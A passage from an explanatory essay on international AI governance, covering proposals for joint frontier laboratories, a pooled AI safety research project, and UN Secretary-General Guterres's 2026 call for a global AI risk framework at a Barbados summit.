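Including more countries also means more people who could steal the weights or recruit a spy. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a guarded site with no internet connection, and cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. That project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and kept the American atomic bomb secret from the public, but spies passed detailed designs to the Soviet Union. Today's companies are vulnerable as well, and a sealed site would probably be harder to steal from than an office full of ordinary laptops. But the weights held there would be more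 valuable, and one theft could end the monopoly that justified building the site.

A public laboratory that reached the frontier could make the race worse. In Gan's model, each extra competitor makes the others less willing to accept delay. The model may overstate the effect of adding a public laboratory, which would have less reason to hurry if it didn't need to win customers. However, the Centre for Future Generations wants its laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy and perhaps one day to advance the most capable systems. Politicians who had spent €30 billion on it would probably press for results.

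The two designs that ban rivals avoid this problem only among their members. Forethought would encourage China to join but doubts that the US would accept China as a founder, and acknowledges that leaving it out could lead to a race or even a conflict. The project's much larger training runs would also bring AGI sooner, but would allow more control over the final stages. That trade-off is reasonable only if the project has no close rival, and China would be one if it were a few months behind.

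### Pooling only the safety research

Governments and companies could share safety research without building frontier models together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers from many countries and give them plenty of computing power and access to advanced models. The project would publish or share safety methods, and companies would keep their own products. Because it would not build frontier models, it would have none to sell or misuse and no reason to race to develop them.

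A joint fund can also reduce free-riding. In the earlier example, a safety test costs $10 million and would save each of six companies $4 million. If they split the cost equally, each pays about $1.7 million and gains $2.3 million. But a company that refused to pay and still received the test would gain the full $4 million. Restricting the test to those who paid would leave other companies' models less safe, so it would be better for governments to pay or to make every large developer contribute.

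Existing funds are small. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million, which is less than Anthropic's operating expenses over three hours. The money came from partners that included the Canadian government, Amazon and Anthropic.

Getting access to companies' best models is the harder problem for a joint project. Ho and colleagues warn that companies would hesitate to share them for fear of losing technical secrets, and that governments might object on security grounds. In November 2024, a network of government safety institutes from several countries ran its first joint test, using Llama 3.1. Meta had already published the model's weights, so no company had to reveal anything. Testing an unreleased model would require a contract like those METR and Transluce have negotiated, but with several governments at once.

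A safety project could also hire researchers away from the companies whose models most need their attention. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers keep their company jobs while also working for the project. Some of the project's findings would inevitably help developers build stronger systems, so it would still need rules about what to publish. These problems are much smaller than those a joint developer would face, but the project would have no power to make a company use its methods or to stop a dangerous training run.

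### Guterres's call for a global framework

At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a framework for managing the risks of AI, backed by independent oversight. The deadline is one year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic rules on transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't yet do these things themselves.

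Guterres also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be accountable in the way aircraft and medicine makers are.

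Companies would still own their models under such a framework, which makes it easier for governments to accept than any of the joint developers. The same rules could later apply to a public laboratory. The outline leaves open who would inspect the models, how much the inspectors would see, and what would happen to a company that refused.

Political interest has grown quickly. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. But a detailed agreement within one year seems unlikely, because Intelsat's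 small group of allies needed two years to reach an agreement and the UN has 193 members. A common form for reporting incidents might be possible within a year.

Some speakers in Barbados suggested using access to markets to put pressure on companies. President Macron wanted to require companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before selling their products. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted to make the power to cut off a model in an emergency a condition of buying it. A small country has little influence over how OpenAI trains its models, but if many small countries set the same condition, the company would have a reason to meet it to keep their business.

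Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that can't afford their own. These would be far too small to train a rival to Claude, but researchers could use them to test models in local languages. A brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI reports that models can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, and local researchers are better placed than the companies to find these weaknesses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to pay for the chips and begin the talks.
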